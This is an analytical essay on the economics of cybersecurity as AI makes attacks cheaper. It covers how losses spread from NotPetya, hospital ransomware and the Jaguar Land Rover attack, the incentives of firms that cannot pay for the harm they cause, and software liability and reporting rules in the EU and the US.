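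AI can also find unsafe settings, which a vendor's patch won't fix. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how engineers at Britain's AI Security Institute spent two weeks testing a copy of their own research platform. They gave AI models an ordinary researcher's access and told them to try to reach other people's data. One model found a five-step route for less than £150, and model time for the whole project cost less than £1,000. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route.

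The cheapest method to set up took the most staff time. When the engineers had a model read the platform's code, it reported more "high" and "critical" problems than the other methods did. Many were less serious than the model's ratings or could not be exploited, and only the institute's most experienced engineers could sort them. A small firm could afford the £1,000 but has no such engineers, so it could end up with a list of alarming warnings and no way to tell which ones matter.

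Chad Heitzenrater, who studies the economics of security, has argued that AI can improve the economics of defence, and the institute's £150 discovery is a good example. But that price applies to one route through one platform. The Center for a New American Security, a research organisation in Washington, warned in September 2025 that defenders might not be able to afford the best AI for everything they must protect, while attackers could still pay to examine one part, because the strongest models use a growing amount of computing (CNAS, 2025). If each check costs £150, a council with 100 systems pays £15,000 to check each once, while an attacker pays £150 to try one. Lower prices help both sides, and the council may still be able to afford checks only on the systems that face the internet.

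Cloud services spare their customers much of this work. An email provider, for instance, can patch its servers once for a million customers. Murphy and Stone agree that customers benefit from the security spending of companies such as Apple and Google, but note that many also run software and systems of their own. A cloud provider also cannot correct every mistake customers make in using its service. The institute's platform, for example, ran on Amazon's cloud, but the error was in the institute's own settings. Moving to a cloud service also makes customers depend on one supplier. Kutscher reports that criminals have broken into suppliers of online software, stolen access keys and used them against the suppliers' customers.

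Some people expect AI to favour defence. Maschmeyer (2026), in *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, argues that AI excels at detection and struggles with deception, which most intrusions need to go unnoticed. This is plausible for an organisation with good monitoring, since ARTEX's attacks are conspicuous. But in the AI Security Institute's test, a basic commercial alarm system flagged none of the AI agent's activity, while a more advanced one caught some of it. Better detection doesn't help the many businesses that don't monitor their systems.

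Defenders also need more reliable tools than attackers do. A criminal whose AI agent makes a mistake loses one attempt, but a hospital that lets an agent block suspicious connections has to be sure that it won't cut off a patient monitor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI tools are hard to adopt in critical sectors because there are no standard methods for checking their quality.

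### The near term and the long term

The National Academies judge that attackers will probably have the advantage first and that defenders may have it later. Garfinkel and Dafoe reach a similar result from the limited supply of flaws, while the National Academies reason from the work organisations do to defend themselves. They expect AI eventually to make defence continuous rather than occasional, with the search for flaws, patching, monitoring and the response to break-ins all using the same up-to-date picture of an organisation's systems. They treat this as a possibility that depends on investment and better incentives. They compare the present with the late 1990s, when companies connected computers to the internet much faster than they learned to protect them, and security improved only after major incidents had led to new practices, rules and insurance.

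The long-term advantage grows with defenders' ability to see their own systems, so organisations that see little of theirs will gain it later. An AI system can't check a server that nobody remembers is there. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) quotes Paul England, a co-author of the review, as saying that the main task is to shorten the interval between the two periods. A large bank may get through that interval in a few years, but a village school could take much longer unless someone else does the work. Programmes that give defenders access to AI are one attempt to provide that help.

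Murphy and Stone add that matching today's best defenders would no longer be enough, because attackers will build exploits sooner than they do now. A school that needs five years to reach a large bank's present standard would still patch too slowly. In June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told boards and executives to act within months rather than years, according to Aspen Digital.

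### Waiting for the first attack

Some organisations could act sooner and choose not to. Murphy and Stone observe that companies tend to increase their security spending sharply only after a successful attack. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore showed in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009) that waiting can be rational. In their model, an attacker repeatedly strikes the weakest point, and the defender doesn't know in advance which point that is. If the defender is uncertain enough, it can cost less to wait for an attack and then repair the point it exposed than to protect everything beforehand.

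Suppose a shop has ten possible weaknesses, each costs $2,000 to fix, and each break-in costs the shop $5,000. Fixing everything in advance costs $20,000. Waiting to fix each weakness until after a break-in costs $7,000 in total if there is one break-in, $14,000 if there are two and $21,000 if there are three. A shop that expects no more than two break-ins over the life of its computers saves money by waiting.

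Cheaper attacks weaken the case for waiting because they make a third break-in more likely. They can also make the first one more expensive, since a shop that loses the only copy of its accounts may go out of business before it can repair anything. But a manager who has seen no attacks for ten years has little reason to think the odds have changed, and will probably find out through a break-in.

The shop's calculation also leaves out other people's losses. If each break-in costs the shop's customers another $20,000, one break-in does $25,000 of damage in total, more than the price of fixing all ten weaknesses. But a shop that expects one break-in would itself still save $13,000 by waiting.

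## Who bears the losses

In the example of the shop, each break-in costs the customers four times as much as it costs the shop. That ratio was only an illustration, but the best study of how a real attack spread from one company to another found a similar one. The loss that falls on the attacked organisation is its private loss, which includes lost sales, repairs and any ransom. The total loss also counts everyone else:

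total loss = private loss + other people's losses − other people's gains.

An attack can shift business from the victim to others. If patients go elsewhere for a week, the attacked hospital loses their fees and a neighbouring hospital earns them. The victim's own loss can therefore overstate the total financial damage while leaving out most of the harm. The main studies of NotPetya and of American hospitals cover attacks from 2021 or earlier, so they provide evidence of how losses spread but not of how much AI adds to them.

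### Customers of the companies NotPetya hit

NotPetya was malicious software that Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 to cripple organisations in Ukraine. It got in through an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used for taxes, and reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries. It looked like ransomware but kept no record of the decryption keys, so its purpose was damage rather than profit.

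*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The eight reported a total of $1.8 billion in costs. The study used a database of business relationships to find 233 of their customers and 320 of their suppliers. It compared the profits of these customers and suppliers from 2014 to 2018 with those of unlinked firms of similar size in the same country and industry. This is a good natural experiment because a manufacturer does not choose a shipping company based on whether it has an office in Ukraine.

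After the attack, the customers' annual operating profit as a share of their assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what a typical firm in the sample earned. Crosignani and colleagues conservatively estimate the customers' lost profits at $7.3 billion. The attacked companies bore about a fifth of the combined $9.1 billion loss. The study found no significant loss among suppliers or the customers' own customers. The damage fell on customers with few alternatives, since those that already bought from five or more suppliers in the attacked company's industry lost nothing.

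Some of the $7.3 billion probably moved between firms instead of disappearing. If an unaffected competitor filled orders that an affected customer could not, the competitor's higher profit widens the measured gap between the two, even though it offsets part of the loss to the economy as a whole. But the study also leaves out unlisted firms, hospitals, government agencies and all companies in Ukraine, the country NotPetya hit hardest.

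The customers kept up investment and employment by spending their cash reserves and drawing on bank credit at higher interest rates than before. Most were large firms with credit already arranged. A small customer without that credit might have had to lay people off.

After NotPetya, customers of the companies it hit were more likely to drop them and find new suppliers. When customers leave, the attacked company bears part of the loss the attack caused them, which gives it a reason to prevent the next attack. This incentive works only where customers can leave, and hospitalized patients usually cannot.

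### Patients and neighbouring hospitals

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay linked 74 ransomware attacks on 163 American hospitals between 2016 and 2021 to the hospitals' bills to Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In the first week, attacked hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer Medicare patients, and their Medicare revenue fell by 19% to 41%. Patient numbers recovered within three weeks. By the study's rough calculation, the average hospital would lose about $1.5 million, or 0.66% of its annual revenue, before paying any investigators or lawyers.

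Patients who were already in hospital when a ransomware attack began were 34% to 38% more likely to die there, according to the published study's abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). In an earlier version of the study, 3% to 4% of comparable patients normally died in hospital, and an attack added 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points, depending on which hospitals served as the comparison. That is one additional death for every 80 to 130 patients. In the most severe attacks, in which hospitals turned away ambulances or delayed treatment, the risk of death rose by 36% to 55%. Among Black patients it rose by 62% to 73%.

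The earlier version found no increase in deaths within 30 days of discharge. The attacks may have hastened deaths that would have come within weeks anyway, or 74 attacks may be too few to reveal an effect on this measure. The lower of the two main estimates of in-hospital deaths was only marginally significant.

Even so, American regulators normally value preventing a death at much more than $1.5 million, the average hospital's lost revenue. By that standard, a single additional death is the larger loss, but the hospital bears little of it unless the family sues.

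Nearby hospitals take in nearly all of the emergency patients that an attacked hospital cannot treat. Only about 4% of American hospitals were attacked in those six years, but McGlave and colleagues estimate that one in four local hospital markets were affected. Much of the revenue an attacked hospital loses is not lost to the health system, because the nearby hospitals earn those fees instead. But they also get more patients than they planned for.

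*Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports crowding at two emergency departments near four San Diego hospitals that ransomware disrupted for a month in May 2021. Daily visits to the two departments rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left before seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but staff scanned stroke patients as quickly as before.

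The San Diego study compares the two departments only with themselves at other times. Their visits were still almost 10% higher in the month after the attacked hospitals recovered than before the attack, so some of the increase may have had another cause, such as patients returning as the pandemic eased. *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals* (2024) covers attacks across California from 2014 to 2020 and found a smaller effect. Emergency visits at nearby hospitals rose by up to 7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital ransomware attacks spike volumes at nearby EDs, study finds*.

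It is less clear whether the crowding kills people. McGlave and colleagues found no increase in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. But *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, cites one in which the share of cardiac-arrest patients at neighbouring hospitals who survived in good condition fell from 40% to 4.5%. Both findings could be right, because cardiac arrests are too rare to change a hospital's overall death rate much. However, in a study with few cardiac arrests, a handful of deaths can change the percentage a great deal.

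Patients can also suffer when attackers hit a hospital's supplier. Straw and colleagues cite reports that the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a British laboratory company, led to cancelled transfusions and operations, 170 incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death.

### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

In late August 2025 a cyberattack led the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) to shut down its computers, and its British factories stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British body that rates the severity of cyber events, estimated that the attack cost the country £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The estimate covers more than 5,000 British organisations and excludes losses abroad. JLR had nearly a thousand direct suppliers, and thousands more companies supplied them.

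The £1.9 billion comes from a model, not from adding up companies' accounts. The centre calculated that each week without production cost JLR's British factories £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, or £540 million over five weeks. It then assumed that production would rise at a constant rate from 8 October to early January. If production started near zero, those twelve weeks would cost as much as six more weeks of shutdown, or about £650 million. The centre published its estimate in October, so much of the loss was still a forecast. The centre based suppliers' losses on the same production schedule and assumed that JLR would help keep its key suppliers in business. If some failed anyway, the true cost would be higher.

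JLR bore more than half of the £1.9 billion, and suppliers and businesses such as dealers bore the rest, according to National Technology's *Jaguar Land Rover hack estimated at £1.9bn as fallout hits suppliers*. With NotPetya, the attacked companies bore only a fifth of the losses, and their suppliers had no measurable loss. One likely reason is that car buyers can choose another make, while a firm that makes parts for one JLR model cannot quickly find another carmaker that needs them. NotPetya hit companies whose services were hard to replace quickly, and most of their suppliers in the study were large firms that could sell elsewhere. In both cases, the firms least able to switch seem to have borne the heaviest losses outside the attacked company.

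Employees bore some of the suppliers' losses. In a survey of 84 West Midlands firms, 77% had suffered from the attack and 45% reported a significant financial impact (Black Country Chamber of Commerce, *Black Country businesses count the cost of JLR cyber-attack*, 2025). In the same survey, 35% had asked staff to work shorter hours and 14% were making redundancies (Claims Journal, 2025). Firms in trouble had the most reason to answer, so these percentages are probably too high for the region. The Cyber Monitoring Centre mentions at least one supplier that survived on a personally guaranteed loan, which puts the guarantor's own property at risk as well as the company's.

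JLR announced job cuts in September 2026. The News International's *Jaguar Land Rover confirms job cuts* (2026) cites a report that attributes the cuts to tariffs and falling sales, so they should not be counted in the cost of the attack.

Taxpayers also took on some of the risk. The British government guaranteed most of a £1.5 billion loan to JLR, according to teiss, a security news site. The guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if JLR repays the loan. Jamie MacColl, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security institute in London, thought a similar rescue unlikely. In RUSI's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025), he pointed to the number of businesses and voters in JLR's supply chain, spread over many constituencies. A clinic or a small parts maker does not have that political influence.

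### People whose data intruders take

A company that loses its customers' records can usually keep operating, so its own loss may be modest while its customers' losses last for years. The 2017 Equifax breach gives an idea of the difference. Surnow's article *Who Pays?*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts Equifax's short-term costs at $221.5 million and its legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million. A court also ordered at least $1 billion of security improvements.

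Even if the whole $700 million had gone to the 148 million people whose records the intruders took, each would have received less than $5. If each of them spent one hour checking accounts, that time would be worth $1.07 billion at the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. That is more than Equifax's short-term costs and settlements combined, which came to between $800 million and $920 million.

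Adding the settlements to the customers' losses would double-count, because the settlements only move part of that loss to the company. The $1 billion of security work is not compensation, since Equifax keeps what it bought.

The one-hour figure is an assumed average, and actual losses vary widely from person to person. Many people probably did nothing and lost nothing, while a victim of identity theft may spend months clearing up false debts. A fraudster could have got the same birth date and address from several breaches, so the victim can seldom prove which one led to the fraud. The company's own losses therefore stay low even when individuals are seriously harmed.

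### Small and large victims

Large organisations lose the most money in an attack, but small ones may lose more in proportion to what they have. The costs the eight companies reported after NotPetya loosely fit this pattern.

| Company | Assets | Reported cost | Cost as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuance | $5.8 billion | $92 million | 1.6% |
| Beiersdorf | $7.7 billion | $43 million | 0.6% |
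| Reckitt Benckiser | $24.2 billion | $117 million | 0.5% |
| FedEx | $33.1 billion | $400 million | 1.2% |
| WPP | $41.6 billion | $15 million | 0.04% |
| Mondelez | $66.8 billion | $180 million | 0.3% |
| Maersk | $68.8 billion | $300 million | 0.4% |
| Merck | $98.2 billion | $670 million | 0.7% |

Eight companies are too few to establish a trend, and even the smallest was far larger than a clinic. There are better reasons to expect small firms to lose a larger share of their revenue. An investigator's fee does not fall in proportion to the client's size. If recovery costs $50,000, a firm with yearly sales of $100 million loses 0.05% of its revenue, and a shop with sales of $500,000 loses 10%. Few small firms also have enough staff to keep operating while they restore their systems. Maersk did both, moving about 80% of its volume by hand while it reinstalled 45,000 computers in ten days.

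Hospitals offer some direct evidence. In the first week of a ransomware attack, outpatient visits fell by 35% at rural hospitals and 22% at urban ones, according to *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?*. A loss of 0.66% of yearly revenue would take a third of the year's profit from a hospital with a 2% margin, and most American hospitals have margins in the low single digits. Neprash is leading a study of the damage at rural hospitals and at safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

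The popular claim that most small firms close within months of a cyberattack cannot be true of attacks in general, and people usually repeat it without a source. In the British government's latest survey, 42% of micro businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year. If most of those had closed, more than a fifth of all micro businesses would disappear every year for this reason alone.

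A narrower claim, that small firms are more likely to close if they lose all their files to ransomware, might be true. Testing it would mean following firms that suffered such a loss and comparing them with similar firms that had no attack, because many small firms close every year anyway. A survey of current businesses would miss the ones that had closed. The comparison would also have to account for insurance, since an insured shop may survive an attack that ruins an uninsured one of the same size. The insurer pays the insured shop's loss and recovers the money from all its customers' premiums.

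### Whether small and foreign firms will lose most

Surnow argues that AI-assisted attacks may harm small firms and firms outside the United States the most. Large companies attract criminals who want large ransoms, such as the $15 million that the casino operator Caesars paid in 2023, but they can also afford the best protection and get the best AI first. For two months after Anthropic released Mythos, only about 50 organisations could use it. Anthropic later raised the number to about 200, still mostly multinationals, and the White House tried to keep the model from foreign firms. Surnow expects security to keep small and foreign firms out of some markets, leaving those markets to fewer and larger companies.

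The ransoms and the number of organisations with access to Mythos are on record. The rest of the argument is inference, and it is doubtful that firms without access will bear the losses. A small or foreign firm does not need access if the makers of its software have used Mythos, as Mozilla did for Firefox. Such a firm may also get a comparable model soon, since open-weight models have trailed the leading ones by only months.

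Small firms may still lose the most, because they install updates late and seldom monitor their systems. Free access to the best model would not change that unless someone at the firm had time to use it. The argument about access applies better to large foreign companies. A German bank, for example, has the staff to use an advanced model and would be worse off if the American government withheld it, though it might be able to buy a similar one elsewhere.

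The prediction that markets will concentrate depends on how the cost of security varies with a firm's size. If adequate protection costs every firm at least $50,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a firm that sells $1 million and 0.005% for a firm that sells $1 billion. Some small firms would close or never start. Surnow also suggests that AI companies could check small firms' systems as a service, without giving them the model. If the price rose with the size of the system, small firms would be at much less of a disadvantage.

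Customers could also make markets more concentrated by refusing to buy from suppliers with weak security. The NotPetya study partly supports this, because customers left the companies that the attack hit. But those companies were among the largest in the world, and the customers formed ties with new suppliers, which could spread business more widely. To test Surnow's prediction, economists would have to compare market shares in industries where security costs rose sharply with those in industries where they did not.

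### When an organisation cannot pay for the harm

Suppose a clinic has a 10% chance of a break-in each year. A break-in would cost the clinic $50,000 and its patients $1 million, and protection that prevents it costs $30,000 a year. The expected total loss is $105,000 a year, so the protection is well worth buying. But if the clinic never has to compensate its patients, its own expected loss is only $5,000 a year, and it saves money by not buying the protection.

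Making the clinic pay for the harm to its patients may not persuade it to buy protection. If everything it owns is worth $200,000, that is the most it can lose, so its expected loss rises only to $20,000, still less than the price of protection. A hospital chain with $50 million and the same risk would face the full expected loss of $105,000 and buy protection. Lawyers and economists call the clinic "judgment-proof" because a court can order it to pay $1 million but cannot collect the full amount.

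More generally, let B be the yearly cost of protection, r the reduction it brings in the chance of a break-in, L the organisation's own loss and H the harm to others. Protection is worthwhile for society if

B < r(L + H).

An organisation with wealth W that is liable for all the harm buys protection only if

B < r × (the smaller of L + H and W).

When W is much smaller than H, the organisation ignores most of the harm it could do. As it gets closer to bankruptcy, it has less to lose and so less reason to protect anyone else.

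The clinic has more reason to buy protection if attacks become more frequent, but not if they only become more harmful to patients. If the chance of a break-in doubles to 20%, the clinic's expected loss rises to $40,000 and protection becomes worth buying. If the harm to patients instead rises from $1 million to $5 million, the clinic can still lose only $200,000, so its decision does not change. AI could make attacks both more frequent and more harmful, because it makes attempts cheaper and could help criminals find the records most useful for blackmail.

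A shortage of cash is a separate problem from weak incentives. A loan would help a clinic that wants the protection but can't find $30,000 this year. It wouldn't change the decision of owners who have correctly worked out that most of the damage from an attack would fall on someone else.

Public bodies such as schools and councils rarely go out of business, so after an attack they raise taxes, ask the government for money or cut services. The people who chose not to pay for security may personally lose little.

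Volunteer maintainers are the extreme case, because a flaw in a free software component can harm millions of people while its maintainer may own very little. Holding the maintainer liable would cover almost none of the damage and might lead them to abandon the component, leaving its users with nobody to write the next patch.

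## Legal liability and disclosure duties

Volunteers who maintain free software can seldom pay damages, but companies that sell products built on it often can. Schneier, in *Information Security and Externalities*, lists four parties to a typical attack: the company that sold the flawed software, the person who wrote the attack tool, the attacker, and the owner of the network. He argues that liability should not fall entirely on any one of them, and objects that the network's owner now bears all the cost. The studies of NotPetya and of hospitals suggest that customers and patients bear much of it too. Courts can seldom reach the attacker, so the practical candidates for liability are the software maker, the organisation the attacker broke into and, more recently, the developer of the AI used in the attack. Laws can also require companies to disclose break-ins without making them pay for the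 damage, and there is much more evidence about these laws.

### Strict liability, negligence and the least-cost avoider

Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care the law requires. Courts can set that level by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent, as the American judge Learned Hand did in a 1947 case. In the notation used earlier for the clinic, leaving out a precaution is negligent when B < r(L + H).

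The least-cost avoider is the party that could prevent a loss most cheaply. Suppose a software maker could remove a flaw for $200,000, while 10,000 clinics would each have to spend $500 to guard against it. The clinics' precautions would cost $5 million, so the maker is the least-cost avoider. A standard result in the economics of law is that this party should bear the whole loss, but Varian notes that this result holds only in rather special circumstances, such as when a system's safety depends on the parties' total effort.

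Suppose a hospital and the maker of its software both contribute to such a system, with an attack pressure of 1. The hospital gains 20 if the system works and pays 1 for each unit of effort. The maker gains 5 and pays 0.5 per unit. Without liability, the hospital does all the work, at a cost of 3.0, and the system is 95% reliable. If the maker has to pay 20 whenever the system fails, it takes over the work, reliability rises to 98%, and the cost of effort falls to 2.0.

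Whether the 20 goes to the hospital or to the state doesn't change anyone's effort in this case. A hospital that expects full compensation has no reason to protect itself, but the cheapest solution didn't require it to. Varian warns that excessive compensation could lead someone to seek an injury, and that every failure could attract many plaintiffs who each ask for as much as possible.

Strict liability fails in a weakest-link system, where everyone has to make an effort. In the earlier example of a bank and a clinic on one system, suppose the clinic had to compensate the bank for every failure. The bank would receive its 20 whether or not the system worked, so it would stop trying, and the system would always fail however hard the clinic tried.

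A negligence rule avoids this problem. At an attack pressure of 1, the best effort for each party is 2.53 units. Suppose a court sets that as the standard and makes a party that falls short pay the other's loss. The clinic's expected net gain is 2.07 if it meets the standard and 0.47 if it falls just short. The bank also has to meet the standard, because it receives no compensation if the system fails despite the clinic's due care. Reliability rises from 80% to 92%. Varian adds that a legal standard gives everyone the same level to aim for, which helps because a weakest-link system can otherwise settle at many different levels.

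The court has to know the best level of effort, which rises as attacks get cheaper. If the attack pressure doubles from 1 to 2, the best effort rises from 2.53 to 3.67, so a standard set before the increase would be too low. At a pressure of 5, meeting the standard would cost the clinic more than it gains, so it would leave the shared system if it could. Liability can therefore drive out weak members instead of improving their security, unless the bank helps pay.

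### Liability and limited wealth

The clinic with $200,000 in assets could not pay for all its patients' losses, a problem the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed. Even then, the choice of liability rule can make some difference. Suppose protection costs the clinic $15,000 a year and halves its 10% annual chance of a break-in. As before, a break-in would cost the clinic $50,000 and its patients $1 million, so the protection prevents an expected loss of $52,500 a year and is well worth buying.

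Under strict liability, the clinic can lose everything in any break-in, whether or not it has protection. Buying protection reduces its expected loss from $20,000 to $10,000, but that $10,000 saving is less than the price, so the clinic doesn't buy it. Under a negligence rule, a clinic that buys protection owes its patients nothing, so its expected loss falls from $20,000 to $2,500. The clinic buys protection in this case because the $17,500 saving is more than the price.

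Under the negligence rule, patients get no compensation if a break-in happens even though the clinic took due care. The rule also fails to encourage precautions if the clinic's wealth is below a certain level. A clinic worth $100,000 would have an expected loss of $10,000 without protection, so neither rule would persuade it to spend $15,000 on protection. Shavell argued that regulation has an advantage in such cases because an inspector can require a precaution before any harm occurs, without having to collect damages afterwards. The clinic would still need the money to pay for the precaution.

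### The software maker

A software maker can remove a flaw once for all its users, and large makers can afford to pay damages. People have debated whether they should since at least 1980, the date of an article cited by Daniel Woods, who also does research for the insurance start-up Coalition. Lawfare's *Bad Code*, a series in favour of liability, argues that users' demand won't produce better software because most have poor security habits. A clinic that can't judge a booking system's security, for example, will not pay more for a safer one.

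Damage also depends on users, who may leave a patch uninstalled. August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?*, modeled this problem, assuming that patching costs users money and that each user who does not patch adds to the risk for the others. They compared three policies: the software maker pays for users' losses from zero-day attacks, the maker pays some or all of users' patching costs, or the government sets a minimum standard for secure development.

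*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* found that making the software maker pay for users' losses mostly made society worse off. According to its summary, the maker tends to raise its price so that fewer people use the product and it has fewer losses to cover. If expected damages came to $20 a user, for example, a $50 program might rise to $70, and a clinic that would have paid up to $60 would do without it. This kind of liability helped only if zero-days were rare enough and the maker had time to improve its software.

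The other policies did better under particular conditions. When zero-days are rare, a government standard can be better than either kind of liability, and making the maker pay all patching costs can also be worthwhile. When zero-days are common, the best policy is for the maker to pay part of the patching costs if patching is fairly cheap, but neither kind of liability helps if patching is expensive. August and Tunca suggest a simple way to share patching costs. The maker could give a discount to customers who keep their software up to date, which it can check.

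Most attacks on weak defenders use known flaws, so they resemble the model's case where zero-days are rare, in which standards and help with patching work best. If AI makes zero-days common in attacks on small organisations too, that conclusion will change, and the cost of patching will matter a great deal. Automatic updates make patching cheap for a shop with ordinary office software but not for a hospital with old scanners. A discount also does little for a clinic where nobody knows how to install the patch. These results come from a model, and no country has tested them by adopting the policies one after another.

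#### Strict liability in the European Union

The European Union has chosen strict liability for a limited range of harms. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product whether it comes on a device or through the cloud. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*.

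Only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies, schools or councils. They can claim for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used even partly for work. It also excludes purely financial losses and breaches of privacy, though people may be able to claim for those under other laws.

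Suppose criminals get into a hospital through a flaw in its software and lock its files. Under the directive, a patient injured because treatment stopped could claim from the software's maker without proving carelessness. The hospital could not claim for its lost revenue or the cost of recovery, and a patient whose records the criminals copied would have to rely on data-protection law. The directive would cover none of the $7.3 billion that customers lost after NotPetya, because it was lost profit and the customers were companies. The directive therefore gives makers a reason to prevent some of the worst harm to patients, but it offers weak defenders almost no financial help.

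A flaw that makes a product less safe than the public can expect may count as a defect, and a criminal's exploiting the flaw does not reduce the maker's liability. The rules on proof also favour the claimant. If the product broke mandatory safety rules, the court presumes that it was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may have to show only that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the harm.

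Liability is harder to establish when a system is unpatched. A maker is liable if it fails to supply the security updates needed to keep a product safe, but not if the owner never installed an update it supplied. A patient harmed at a hospital that patches late may therefore have to sue the hospital instead of the maker. To hold the maker liable, the patient could argue that the product was already defective when the hospital bought it. The maker could answer that nobody could have discovered the flaw at the time, even with the most advanced knowledge available. Cheap AI searches should make that defence harder to use, because a maker can hardly call a flaw undiscoverable if a widely available model finds it for $100.

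A maker cannot limit its liability to injured people by contract, and national law cannot cap it. These rules do not help an injured person if a small software firm goes bankrupt, so the directive lets member states set up compensation funds. If a small firm's software becomes part of a larger company's product, the larger company may agree not to seek reimbursement from the small firm, though the small firm may not have the bargaining power to get such an agreement. The injured person can still claim from either of them.

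The directive mostly exempts volunteer maintainers, because it does not apply to free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The exemption ends if the supplier charges for the software, or asks for personal data and uses it for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. If a company builds the free software into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for flaws in that component. This puts the cost on a party that has money and chose to use the component. The company might respond by paying someone to maintain the component, or by sending the volunteer a long list of security questions.

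#### Reporting and update duties in the European Union

The duty to issue updates comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, not the Product Liability Directive. The Act is a separate EU law on the security of connected hardware and software, and it takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are using. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, an early warning is due within 24 hours of the manufacturer becoming aware of the problem, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The final report on an incident is due within a month, and the final report on a flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

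These reports go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. Their value to a small organisation depends on what the authorities and its suppliers do with them. A response team could warn hospitals to disconnect a product hours after the first attack. But a central collection of flaws that have no patch yet would also help attackers. A response team may also delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances.

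The duty also covers old products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But manufacturers do not have to search their old products for flaws, and some have a reason not to, because a manufacturer that never looks has nothing to report.

The Cyber Resilience Act's remaining duties start on 11 December 2027, according to another law firm's guide, Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). Stanislavova (2026), in *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, still gave December 2027 as the date on 7 December 2026. Manufacturers will then have to meet security requirements before they can sell a product in the EU, and deal with flaws for as long as they support it. Tsai (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a software developer who describes the update duty as free security updates for at least five years. The Act allows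 a shorter period for products that people are likely to use for less than five years.

The rule closest to August and Tunca's government standard will therefore leave out much of the equipment that weak defenders own. It generally exempts products sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies them later. A hospital that buys a scanner in November 2027 and keeps it for 15 years may have no legal right to updates. For newer products, the two EU laws should reinforce each other, because a court can presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory security rule.

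The Act has lighter rules for open-source "stewards", organisations such as foundations that support free software meant for commercial use. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* describes the system manufacturers now use for reporting and says that stewards will use it once their own duty applies.

#### Policy in the United States

In March 2023 the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law to make software makers liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, with protection for those that followed secure methods. The proposed rule was based on negligence, unlike the EU's strict liability. Congress did not pass such a law before Biden left office in January 2025. That June, President Trump cancelled a plan to make federal contractors submit proof that they develop software securely. Customers mostly depend on their contracts, and Lawfare's series discusses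 a line of court decisions that interpret software licences against the user.

There is no outcome data on strict liability for insecure software. The EU directive covers only products sold after 9 December 2026, so no court can yet have awarded damages under it. Manufacturers have been reporting flaws for only three months. It will take years to find out whether software has fewer flaws, prices have risen, or small makers have left the market. Even then, economists will have no obvious comparison group inside the EU, because every member state will have had much the same rules from about the same date.

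### The organisation that attackers broke into

Only the organisation that runs a system can install its patches, turn on two-factor login and keep backups offline. This makes it the least-cost avoider for many attacks on known flaws. The FortiGate campaign relied on weak firewall passwords, which a penalty on the manufacturer would not have changed, although a manufacturer can ship devices that reject such passwords.

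A breached organization's ability to pay damages varies widely, from a company like Equifax to a clinic with little that a court can take. If a public hospital pays $1 million to patients after an attack, it has $1 million less for treating other patients. But the threat of having to pay might lead a hospital to install its updates before an attack.

Causation is easiest to show when an attack stops a service. A patient's lawyer can compare when a scanner failed with when treatment should have started. Causation is much harder to show after data theft. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, notes that people who sue after a breach often struggle to establish their damages and their right to sue.

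Liability also gives an organisation a reason to keep quiet about break-ins. A healthcare provider that expects to pay $500,000 if patients learn of a break-in, and nothing if they don't, may avoid investigating too closely. Rules that punish concealment reduce this temptation, but only if somebody is likely to find out.

Some American states use safe harbours instead of heavier penalties to encourage small firms to improve their security. A safe harbour protects an organisation from some or all liability if it has taken specified precautions. Ohio's 2018 law gives businesses a defence against certain claims after a data breach if they have a written security programme that reasonably follows a recognised standard. Texas's Senate Bill 2610, in force since September 2025, covers businesses with fewer than 250 employees and sets lighter requirements for the smallest. A firm with fewer than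 20 employees may qualify with measures such as a password policy and staff training.

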